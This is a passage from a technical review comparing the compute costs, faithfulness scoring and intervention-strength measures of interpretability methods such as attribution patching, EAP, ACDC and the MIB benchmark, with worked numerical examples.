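For example, testing 12 blocks of 12 heads takes 12 passes. If the three most important heads are in the two top-ranked blocks, finding them takes 24 more passes, one for each head in those blocks. The search then takes 36 passes, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Smaller blocks would each take fewer passes to search, but there would be more blocks to test.

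Every method except the iterative one assumes that effects roughly add up, meaning that patching two heads together changes the output by about the sum of their separate effects. Backup heads violate this assumption because the effect of patching one head depends on whether the other is still working.

To summarise a whole curve of costs in one number, Kramár and colleagues divide each cost by that of an oracle that knows the true order and so needs only $K$ checks. They then take a weighted geometric mean:

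$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

The weight $1/K$ gives the top 1 to 10 about as much influence as the top 10 to 100. It also makes the score sensitive to compute used before the first check. If attribution patching and AtP\* both ranked the 144 heads perfectly on one prompt pair, attribution patching would score 1.8 with 4 units used before the first check, while AtP\* would score 5.3 with 30. The effect is smaller in a model with many more components, but Kramár and colleagues themselves warn that GradDrop can look worse on this score even when it prevents a serious miss.

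The AtP\* paper tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it further. On attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations it repairs tend to occur on particular pairs.

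Relaxing the target to 90% of the top components showed that the components AtP\* missed were a small minority. The ranking also held up fairly well on a pair of unrelated text fragments, which differ by more than a swapped name. But the tests covered only three individual pairs and two larger sets, because finding the true effects requires the exhaustive patching that AtP\* is meant to avoid.

### Second-order corrections

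Attribution patching treats the rest of the network as a straight line. Zhang and Wang add the next term in the approximation, which accounts for curvature:

$$\hat{\Delta} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. $H$ is too large to write out, but a program can compute the product $H\delta$ with a second backward pass through the gradient calculation.

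If the change is large, one correction may not be enough, so a multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal parts and corrects each in turn. For example, moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$ raises $x^3$ by 7. The gradient alone predicts 3, the corrected estimate is 6, and two corrected half-steps give 6.75. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, which agrees with the theoretical error bound, which shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

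Zhang and Wang score each method by its average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They measure compute in backward passes per head per prompt. Attribution patching uses 1, the single correction uses 2, and $K$ steps use $2K$. The main competing method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at $S$ points between the old and new activations and uses $S$.

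They claim that five steps, at cost 10, beat Integrated Gradients at cost 35. They also claim an advantage of 1.2 points at matched cost. Both results come from a single setting, Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, which they chose because they expected attribution patching to do badly there:

| Method | Cost | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 22.34% |
| Single correction | 2 | 47.48% |
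| Five-step correction | 10 | 18.03% |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 17.26% |
| Integrated Gradients | 35 | 18.47% |
| Median of the 5-, 10- and 20-step corrections | about 40 | 17.57% |
| Integrated Gradients | about 40 | 18.77% |

When both methods have a compute budget of 10, Integrated Gradients has the lower error, although the difference isn't statistically significant. The claim that the five-step correction is more accurate with less compute depends on comparing it with a version of Integrated Gradients that uses more compute and has a higher error than the one at 10. Integrated Gradients' reported error rises with more steps, which is strange because more steps should bring it closer to the true effect. Until someone explains this, the results at budgets of 35 and 40 are weak evidence that the correction is more efficient.

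Counting the median as about 40 model passes is defensible, because the 20-step version already visits every point that the other two versions need. Running the three separately would take 70. The nine settings that Zhang and Wang compared at 10 passes give a fairer summary than the single hard case. Seven were ties, and the five-step correction won the other two by 0.34 and 0.22 points.

A bigger problem is that the comparison omits exact patching, which needs only one forward pass per head beyond the two shared runs. If five correction steps do need ten backward passes for each head, they take 25 units of compute once forward passes are included. Ten points of Integrated Gradients take 30. Both methods would then use far more compute to estimate a head's effect than exact patching needs to measure it exactly.

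Integrated Gradients can take more passes than exact patching on larger models. Zhang and Wang describe it as infeasible on Llama-3.1-8B, where 10 points for each of 1,024 heads take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching needs 1,026 forward passes per prompt, and they used it as the standard for measuring every method's error.

The single correction could still be worthwhile if all the heads shared one product $H\delta$. Zhang and Wang describe this approach and report that it takes 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But head 1's share of a joint product includes interaction terms with every other head, such as $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\delta_2$, whereas exact patching changes one head at a time. The shared product therefore estimates a slightly different quantity.

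Their proposal for saving compute, correcting only the heads with unreliable estimates, has an accounting gap. They report 97% of the full benefit at 28% of the cost. The reliability score that selects the heads is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

and its numerator is twice the size of the correction. Anyone who has calculated the score for every head has already done the work needed to correct them all. The saving would be real if the score came from a cheap shared product and only the flagged heads then received the more expensive multi-step correction.

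### Dividing a budget between learning and checking

Guided-AP, the correction method of Zhang and colleagues, has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer. It sorts the layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, splits them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each group. It then uses the median error of these 64 pilot neurons to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron in the layer. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

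This works when most errors have the same sign. Suppose five unpatched estimates are too low by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Their total error is 10, and raising them all by 2 would reduce it to 2, a gain of 8. If the pilot by chance gives a shift of 1 instead, the total error is 5, so 3 of that gain is lost. The pilot also uses patches that could have gone to large estimates. If those patches would have removed another 3 units of error, the net gain is 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that the net gain always equals the error removed by the best common shift, minus the error added by misestimating that shift, minus the error the pilot's patches would have removed elsewhere.

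They also tried skipping the pilot and taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which the baseline checks anyway. This increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it for Gemma-2-9B on the Mary-and-John task. The neurons with the largest estimates evidently have unusual errors, so their median error is a poor estimate for the rest.

The verify-more baseline checks as many of the largest estimates as it can in the time Guided-AP takes, including the pilot and the calculation of the shift. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, Guided-AP's average error was still 14% to 18% lower than the baseline's.

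Results vary more across tasks when the methods are compared at fixed accuracy instead of fixed time. To reach a relative error of 1% on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer on the Mary-and-John task, while verify-more took 16.37. On subject-verb agreement, Guided-AP took 1.25 seconds and verify-more took 0.43. On factual completion, Guided-AP only got down to 1.20% because its budget was fixed at 256. The best method therefore depends on both the task and the accuracy the researcher needs.

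Zhang and colleagues also timed the second-order correction, and two of them are the researchers who proposed it. These are the results for the Mary-and-John task on Gemma-2-9B, with error as a share of the total size of all true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Verify-more | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Single correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
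| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the whole layer. It was also slower on the other two tasks, where exact patching took 53 and 69 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the software. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian product took as long as about 15 exact patches, but the patches ran 16 at a time and the products ran one by one. Better batching would narrow the gap and could reverse the result. At 25 units each, 256 five-step corrections use 6,400 units, less than half the number needed to patch the whole layer exactly, but exact patches of the same 256 neurons would use only 258 units.

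### Searching for circuits edge by edge

An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. Circuit researchers often test edges instead of whole components to find out where a head's information comes from and where it goes. This requires considerably more tests.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which matches the figure in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026). Each head has three inputs: the query and key, which together determine where it attends, and the value, which is what it copies. Each input can receive information from the token embeddings and from every component in earlier layers, which gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges go into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

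ACDC, an automated circuit search, tests edges by exact patching and removes those that matter little. According to Wu and Barez, methods of this type need two forward passes for each edge, or 64,982 passes for one prompt. Storing the unpatched result would roughly halve that number. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from the usual two forward passes and one backward pass, which use 4 units of compute.

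Timings are consistent with the low count for EAP. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on one GPU, EAP scored GPT-2 small's edges in 1.6 seconds using 100 examples. If each unit of compute took the same time, running 64,982 passes for each of the 100 examples would take about seven hours. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 179,749 edges, EAP took 5.9 seconds.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which introduced EAP, states that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This can't be right if ACDC tests each edge once. A model with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, each with at most three edges, so ACDC runs fewer than $1.5n^2$ tests. Doubling the number of nodes makes the search about four times as long. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the input and output. If each extra node doubled the work, ACDC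 would need over $10^{47}$ passes and could never finish on this model, yet the paper compares EAP with ACDC on it. Exponential time would be needed to test every subset of edges, which ACDC doesn't do.

Quadratic growth still requires a lot of compute, so Syed and colleagues left exact patching of every edge out of their GPT-2 small experiments. They included it only for a Python documentation-completion task in a much smaller model, where EAP's estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Even so, EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks.

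EAP, which takes less compute, also restricts the choice of metric. KL divergence is a common measure of how far an intervention moves the model's output. It is zero when nothing has changed, and because it can't be negative, that is its minimum and the gradient there is also zero. EAP would use that gradient and estimate that no edge has any effect. ACDC can use KL divergence because it makes the change and measures the result.

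Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges. This hybrid improved on EAP alone in the documentation task. If EAP kept 1,000 edges, ACDC would need about 2,000 passes per prompt instead of 64,982. The hybrid is a more useful baseline for a new circuit method than ACDC alone, which is easy to beat on compute.

### When does a one-off cost pay for itself?

Suppose method A has a one-off cost $F_A$ and then costs $c_A$ for each use, and method B costs $F_B$ and $c_B$. After $n$ uses the totals are $F_A + nc_A$ and $F_B + nc_B$. They are equal when

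$$n = \frac{F_A - F_B}{c_B - c_A}$$

If A takes more compute at the start but less per use, its total compute is lower after $n$ uses. If it takes more at the start and more per use, its total is always higher. The formula compares only compute, so it is a fair way to choose between methods only if both do the job well enough.

Consider a company that wants to flag dangerous requests to its chatbot. Method A is a probe on the chatbot's own activations. Method B is a separate language model of the same size, which reads each conversation and gives a verdict. To train the probe, the company runs the chatbot on 2,000 labelled conversations, at one pass each. The probe then costs almost nothing per conversation, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. The classifier needs no training but costs one pass per conversation. The break-even point is

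$$n = \frac{2{,}000 - 0}{1 - 0} = 2{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

A classifier a tenth of the size would use 0.1 passes per conversation and raise the break-even point to 20,000 conversations. Tuning the classifier's prompt lowers the break-even point. If the company tries 50 prompts for the full-sized classifier on 100 conversations each, it uses 5,000 passes before the classifier goes into use, and the probe takes less compute from the start. The calculation leaves out the cost of labelling, which could easily exceed the cost of compute.

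A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter classifier needs about 16 billion per token. A linear probe on one of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, which have 4,096 numbers each, needs about 8,000 operations, roughly two million times fewer. This saving depends on the chatbot running anyway. If the company wants to search stored conversations, it has to run the model again on each one, and the probe loses its advantage over a classifier the same size as the model.

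A second version of Guided-AP shows how much the number of uses can matter. It learns from earlier prompts which attention heads tend to have large errors, then uses this to choose which heads to check on new prompts. The learning stage took 384 to 1,050 seconds, including loading the model. If it takes 400 seconds and an exact check takes 0.009 seconds, the same time would be enough for about 44,000 exact checks. That is about 444 extra checks per prompt in an analysis of 100 prompts, but only about 4 in an analysis of 10,000.

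Zhang and colleagues found that verify-more was better throughout at 100 prompts. At 1,000 prompts it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learning was never significantly better. Where learning was projected to overtake verify-more, the break-even point ranged from 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 checks per prompt. These projections are extrapolated from measured compute and 100 test prompts, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. A paper that tested only 10,000 prompts, or left the learning stage out of its compute count, could recommend learning to people who would do better without it.

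SAEs require much more one-off compute. To test their correction on SAE features, Zhang and Wang used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small that expand 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Each SAE has about 38 million weights. Training one takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or 226 million operations, while running GPT-2 small takes about 248 million per token. Each training token therefore takes nearly two passes' worth of compute, one to produce the activation and 0.9 to train the SAE on it.

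With 300 million training tokens, the total would equal about 41 million passes over the 14-token example sentence. That is enough compute to run exact patching of all 144 heads on 100 prompt pairs about 2,800 times. Someone who trains an SAE for each of the 12 layers can use the same model runs to produce the activations for all of them, but has to repeat the rest of the computation for each layer.

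Using an SAE usually doesn't save enough compute to offset its training. It adds a step whenever someone reads or changes an activation, and it creates more components to test. In a model with 12 heads per layer, Zhang and Wang found about 2,500 features with a measurable effect in each of two layers across 50 prompts. The extra compute is worthwhile only if SAEs give better results, such as features that people can understand or probes that classify more accurately.

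Zhang and Wang didn't have to train these SAEs, so they spent no compute on training. Compute per use matters most to a researcher deciding whether to download an SAE, but training compute may determine whether a researcher trains SAEs for a new model. Wu and Barez give training compute as one reason for finding circuits directly in the original model. A comparison that includes an SAE can inform both decisions by listing training compute separately from compute per use and stating who trained the SAE.

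## Circuit size: the same number of components

A larger circuit is usually more faithful because more of the model's edges keep their original values instead of receiving replacements. A circuit with all the edges is the full model, so it is 100% faithful regardless of the method used to select them. A faithfulness score of 90% therefore means little without the circuit's size.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used two methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, to search for circuits in Pythia models with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that averages the gradient over several points. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits got 88% of prompts right. EAP-IG's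 circuits got 2% right with the same number of edges as ACDC's and 60% with five times as many. A new method that scored 40% could beat EAP-IG or lose to it, depending on which size of EAP-IG circuit a paper reported.

### Scoring a method at many sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares circuit-finding methods over a range of sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

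$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component ablated. The metric $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to a second, counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement values.

Suppose $m$ is 3.5 for the full model on the Mary-and-John sentence. In the empty circuit, every component takes its value from the prompt whose answer is John, so $m$ is −3.5. A circuit with an $m$ of 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.3/7, or 0.9. A circuit that leaves out the heads that lower $m$ might have an $m$ of 4.2, which gives a faithfulness of 1.1. Faithfulness can therefore rise above 1 and come back down as the circuit grows.

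Whether 1.1 is better than 1 depends on the goal, so MIB has two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help with the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the full model, including the components that hurt, and 0 is best:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

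Here $C_k$ is the method's circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the model's edges. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges) and join the points with straight lines.

Three invented methods, measured at three sizes, show how the scores behave:

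| Method | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.815 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.780 | 0.120 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.030 | 0.130 |

A's area is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.815, and B's is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.78. C has the best CPR and the worst CMD because it overshoots.

A beats B on both scores, yet B is better with 50% of the edges. B is also the better choice for a circuit that is 95% faithful, because by linear interpolation it needs 47% of the edges, while A needs 75%. The average doesn't show that the curves cross, whether they do so once or several times.

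The average also weights the ten sizes very unequally, because each counts in proportion to the stretch of the axis around it, and the sizes are close together at the small end. The 50% circuit has 40% of the total weight, while the six smallest sizes, up to 5% of edges, share 7.4%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of edges or below, and everything from 5% upwards, would have a nearly perfect CMD of 0.034. But small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. ACDC's circuits in Makou and colleagues' four larger models kept between 2.8% and 12.3% of the edges. A logarithmic axis would give small sizes more influence, much as the weight $1/K$ did in the relative cost of verified recall. Publishing the ten values would let readers choose their own weights.

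### MIB's results by method

These are CMD scores for four of MIB's settings, with counterfactual replacement values throughout. "Names" is the Mary-and-John task.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
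| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

One version of EAP-IG takes the intermediate points between the two prompts' inputs, and the other takes them between activations, layer by layer. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask over all edges at once to choose which to keep. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without intervening on the model. The dashes mark methods that needed too much time or memory.

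If a method recovered nothing at 50% of edges or below, its CMD would be 0.75, since the curve would rise from 0 to 1 only over the second half of the axis. Random circuits score 0.68 to 0.75 on MIB's language models, so a random half of a model's edges appears to recover very little.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of EAP-IG is the best method on average. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead over plain EAP depends on one of the 11 combinations of task and language model. Across all 11, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP averages 0.075. Without the names task on Qwen, EAP-IG averages 0.073 and EAP averages 0.068. EAP-IG also uses five gradient steps where EAP uses one.

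Exact patching measures each edge's effect without approximation, so its poor scores on Qwen are surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they gave it fewer examples because it is slow, which would mean the methods were compared on unequal data. Second, it measures edges one at a time, and those effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. The second reason can't be the full explanation, because uniform gradient sampling considers edges jointly and still isn't the best method overall.

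EAP-IG's good results here are hard to reconcile with its 2% on the copying task, but the tasks and models differ, and picking the right word from the whole vocabulary is harder than preferring one name to another. The weighting probably matters too, since a failure at 2.8% of edges would barely affect CMD. Makou and colleagues attribute the failure to EAP-IG ranking edges independently, which means its top edges may not connect into a path. An edge has no effect unless another edge in the circuit carries its signal onwards. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, found a similar pattern in image models. Their search, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision, and its circuits were about ten times smaller than EAP-IG's at comparable accuracy. Both results favour exact, sequential tests when the circuit has to be small, although these tests take far more compute.

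A community competition has since used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the same metric, area under the faithfulness curve, and the leaderboard remains open to new methods. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored ensembles, which combine several circuit-finding methods. An ensemble can meet the same circuit-size limit as a single method while using the compute of all its members.

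### Counting heads, edges and neurons

Ten per cent of the heads and ten per cent of the edges are different budgets. MIB measures all circuit sizes in edges. A head or MLP counts as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of its neurons (here, the entries of its output vector), each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge. For example, if a circuit includes 192 of an MLP's 768 neurons, each of the MLP's outgoing edges counts as a quarter of an edge.

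A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the three inputs of the 132 heads in later layers, 12 to MLPs and one to the output. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges has room for 324, so it can't include even one such head whole. Mueller and colleagues think this explains why methods that choose whole nodes do badly, as on GPT-2, where the node method scored 0.38 against 0.03 for EAP. Counting edges makes sense for a researcher who wants to trace connections, but one who wants a short list of heads to study should count heads, and the node method might do much better by that count.

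Two circuits with the same number of selected edges can also keep different numbers of edges during evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, as Makou and colleagues call it, only the selected edges carry their original values. Source-level evaluation, which they describe as the usual practice, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Selecting one edge from a first-layer head in GPT-2 small would then keep all 409 of that head's outgoing edges.

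They measured the difference on the edges that ACDC had selected for all five of their prompt groups, which differed in word frequency. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of this shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A paper that tested its own circuit at source level and a competitor's at edge level could therefore report a large advantage even if the two circuits had identical edges.

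The graphs need to match as well. Żukowska and colleagues gave each attention block a single input instead of one for each head, which cut the number of possible edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads. They used the same simplified graph for the competing methods, so their percentages are comparable with one another, but not with those from a paper that uses the full graph. Bleher's *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) deals with a harder mismatch, since his method finds links between groups of neurons and the established methods find links between pairs. He compared the methods only on edges that both can represent, where they agreed. This is fair but leaves out the larger groups, which are the reason for using his method.

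### The replacement value

Faithfulness depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. The usual choices are zero, the mean, the value from another random input (resampling), the value from a matched counterfactual prompt, and an optimised constant.

Li and Janson, who proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways in which an ablation can do harm. It deletes information that the component carried, and it may also insert misleading information. Replacing a name mover's output with its value from another sentence, for example, can actively point later layers to the wrong name. To reduce the second effect, they choose the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

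$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

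Li and Janson compared the replacements on single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 88.9% as much as using counterfactual values. By this measure, zero ablation makes a typical component look nine times as important as it is, while optimal ablation and counterfactual values give similar results. If one circuit is scored with zeros and another of the same size with optimised constants, their scores are almost useless for judging which has the better edges.

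Optimised constants add a separate budget of fitted parameters, because researchers fit them to data from the task. One vector of 768 numbers for each head and MLP in GPT-2 small makes about 120,000 parameters. Each constant is the same for every input, but it can still encode what the answers have in common. If most prompts had the answer "Mary", a constant could raise Mary's logit every time, and a circuit that did nothing useful would get credit for the constant's effect.

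A method also gains an advantage if it searches with the same replacement value that the test uses. MIB tests with counterfactual values. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with counterfactual values most resembles the test. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked how highly each search ranked the true edges, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here counterfactual values did worst, scoring 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimised constants. This is only one artificial model, but it suggests that much of the advantage in the main results came from matching the test rather than from finding better edges.

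Li and Janson's own experiments have the opposite mismatch. Refitting the constants for every candidate circuit isn't feasible with ACDC and EAP, so the experiments ran these baselines with counterfactual values and then tested the resulting circuits with optimised constants. This switch may explain some of the baselines' disadvantage in that test.

The copying experiments show how much the choice of replacement values can change the result for a fixed set of edges. Makou and colleagues took the shared core in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and added edges that ACDC had selected for only one group of prompts. Accuracy on that group rose by 45.0 percentage points when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, by 36.1 with means and by 0.1 with zeros. Zeroing left the model near chance with or without the extra edges, so that test couldn't detect whether they were useful.

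Even when a paper describes the replacement as "another input's value", it should specify which input. Mueller and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues (2024), note that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, a circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence.

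### Control circuits of the same size

A circuit of a given size should at least beat other sets of edges of that size. Makou and colleagues drew 100 random sets for each of their 75 circuits, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but the test is easy to pass because random edges seldom connect into a path from input to output. In MIB, even a random half of a model's edges recovered very little.

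Żukowska and colleagues used same-size controls to test an intervention against typographic attacks on image models such as OpenCLIP. In such an attack, the word "orange" written across a photo of a dog can make the model label the photo "orange". The researchers found circuits that carry the effect of the text, and subtracted the direction associated with that effect from the outputs of the components where the circuits' edges start. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

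They repeated the procedure on the same number of edges from outside the circuit. The attack's success rate didn't fall until the model's general performance had deteriorated badly, and strong steering up to the middle layers made the attack more successful. Random edges from the whole graph reduced the success rate somewhat, but less consistently than the circuit did.

In a second experiment, the task was to match images with captions, some of which other researchers had altered by inserting words for weapons. OpenCLIP wrongly retrieved an altered caption for 11.68% of harmless images. Steering along three weapon-related circuits lowered this to between 4.86% and 5.69%, and steering along random edges, matched in number to the circuits' edges, lowered it to between 8.79% and 9.23%. Random edges would therefore account for about 40% of the improvement, all of which would have been credited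 to the circuits without this control.

Randomly drawn edges can include some of the circuit's own, which makes the control look more effective, and the overlap grows with the size of the circuit. Edges drawn from outside the circuit avoid this overlap, but the search rejected them because they had little effect, so they are easier to beat than randomly drawn edges. Neither control fixes the number of components that the intervention changes. Steering acts on the outputs of the components where the edges start, and 100 edges might start from 10 components or from 80.

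A circuit can beat every random set of its size and still be one of many that work equally well, so a second run of the same search is a much harder control to beat. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each group of prompts, with new words each time. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet the circuits' accuracy on data from another run was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own data.

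## Intervention strength: equal vector length or equal change in output

Circuit size limits how many parts of a model an intervention can change, but not how much it changes them. Steering usually changes a single layer, so the size of the change matters more, and a vector can outperform one with a better direction just because it is longer.

A very strong intervention makes the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* when they tested how well a second language model could match steered text to a short description of the feature behind it. Text that never varies is easy to match, so they recommend comparing interventions only at a fixed strength. Deciding how to measure strength is difficult.

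### Ways to measure strength

The simplest measure of an intervention's strength is the length, or norm, of the vector it adds, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If an intervention changes several tokens, it adds a vector at each one, and its total norm is the length of those vectors joined into one. Suppose one patch has lengths 3 and 4 at two tokens, and another has lengths 4 and 3. Both have a total norm of 5, so matching total norms rescales neither patch. Matching the second patch to the first token by token would scale it by 3/4 at the first token and by 4/3 at the second.

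Steering vectors of the same length can have very different effects in different models. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered two models with vectors of length 1 multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. For each task, they chose the $\alpha$ that gave the strongest effect before the text became repetitive or garbled. The chosen values were 2 to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2 2B.

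The length of the added vector can also differ from the distance the activation moves. To keep the text fluent, Eshraghi and colleagues shrink each steered activation back to its original length. If an activation has length 10 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length 14.1, and shrinking it back to length 10 leaves it 7.7 from where it started.

KL divergence measures the change in the model's output instead. If the model gives next token $y$ the probability $p(y)$ without the intervention and $q(y)$ with it, then

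$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.9 and John 0.1, and steering changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A researcher can measure KL on the input being tested or average it over unrelated prompts.

Some methods steer only part of a text, which adds another measure, the share of tokens they change. Each measure leaves something free:

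| Measure | Equal for all methods | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total norm | overall length of the change | direction, spread over tokens, change in output |
| Norm at each token | length at every token | direction, change in output |
| KL on the evaluated input | size of the output change on that input | which answers gain or lose, vector length |
| KL on unrelated prompts | average output change on those prompts | output change on the test inputs |
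| Share of tokens | how many tokens change | which tokens, and how far each one moves |

### Why equal length is not equal change in output

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_c(y)$ be the probability of next token $y$ after adding $cv$ to the activation. The KL divergence from $p_0$ to $p_c$ has zero slope at $c = 0$, which is also why edge attribution patching can't use it. For small steps, the leading term is therefore the quadratic one:

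$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_c) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c^2 \, v^\top F v, \qquad v^\top F v = \sum_y p_0(y) \left( \frac{d \ln p_c(y)}{dc} \right)^2_{c=0}$$

The quantity $v^\top F v$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output is to movement along $v$. As the activation starts to move, the log-probability of each possible next token rises or falls at some rate. The quantity is the average of these squared rates, weighted by each token's probability. A direction that raises every logit equally has zero sensitivity, because the probabilities stay the same. A direction that mainly affects very unlikely tokens usually has low sensitivity too.

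For example, take an activation with only two numbers and

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of length $c = 0.1$ along the first axis gives a KL of ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. The same step along the second axis gives ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. The second step has to be twice as long to reach 0.02, because KL grows with the square of the length.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a behaviour score rises by 3 for each unit of movement along the first axis and by 2 along the second. At equal length, 0.1, the first direction raises the score by 0.3 and the second by 0.2. At equal KL, 0.02, the first still raises it by 0.3, but the second now raises it by 0.4. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give a general formula for this. If a behaviour score rises by $g$ for each unit of movement along $v$, a small KL budget $\kappa$ allows a total rise of about

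$$g \, \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}$$

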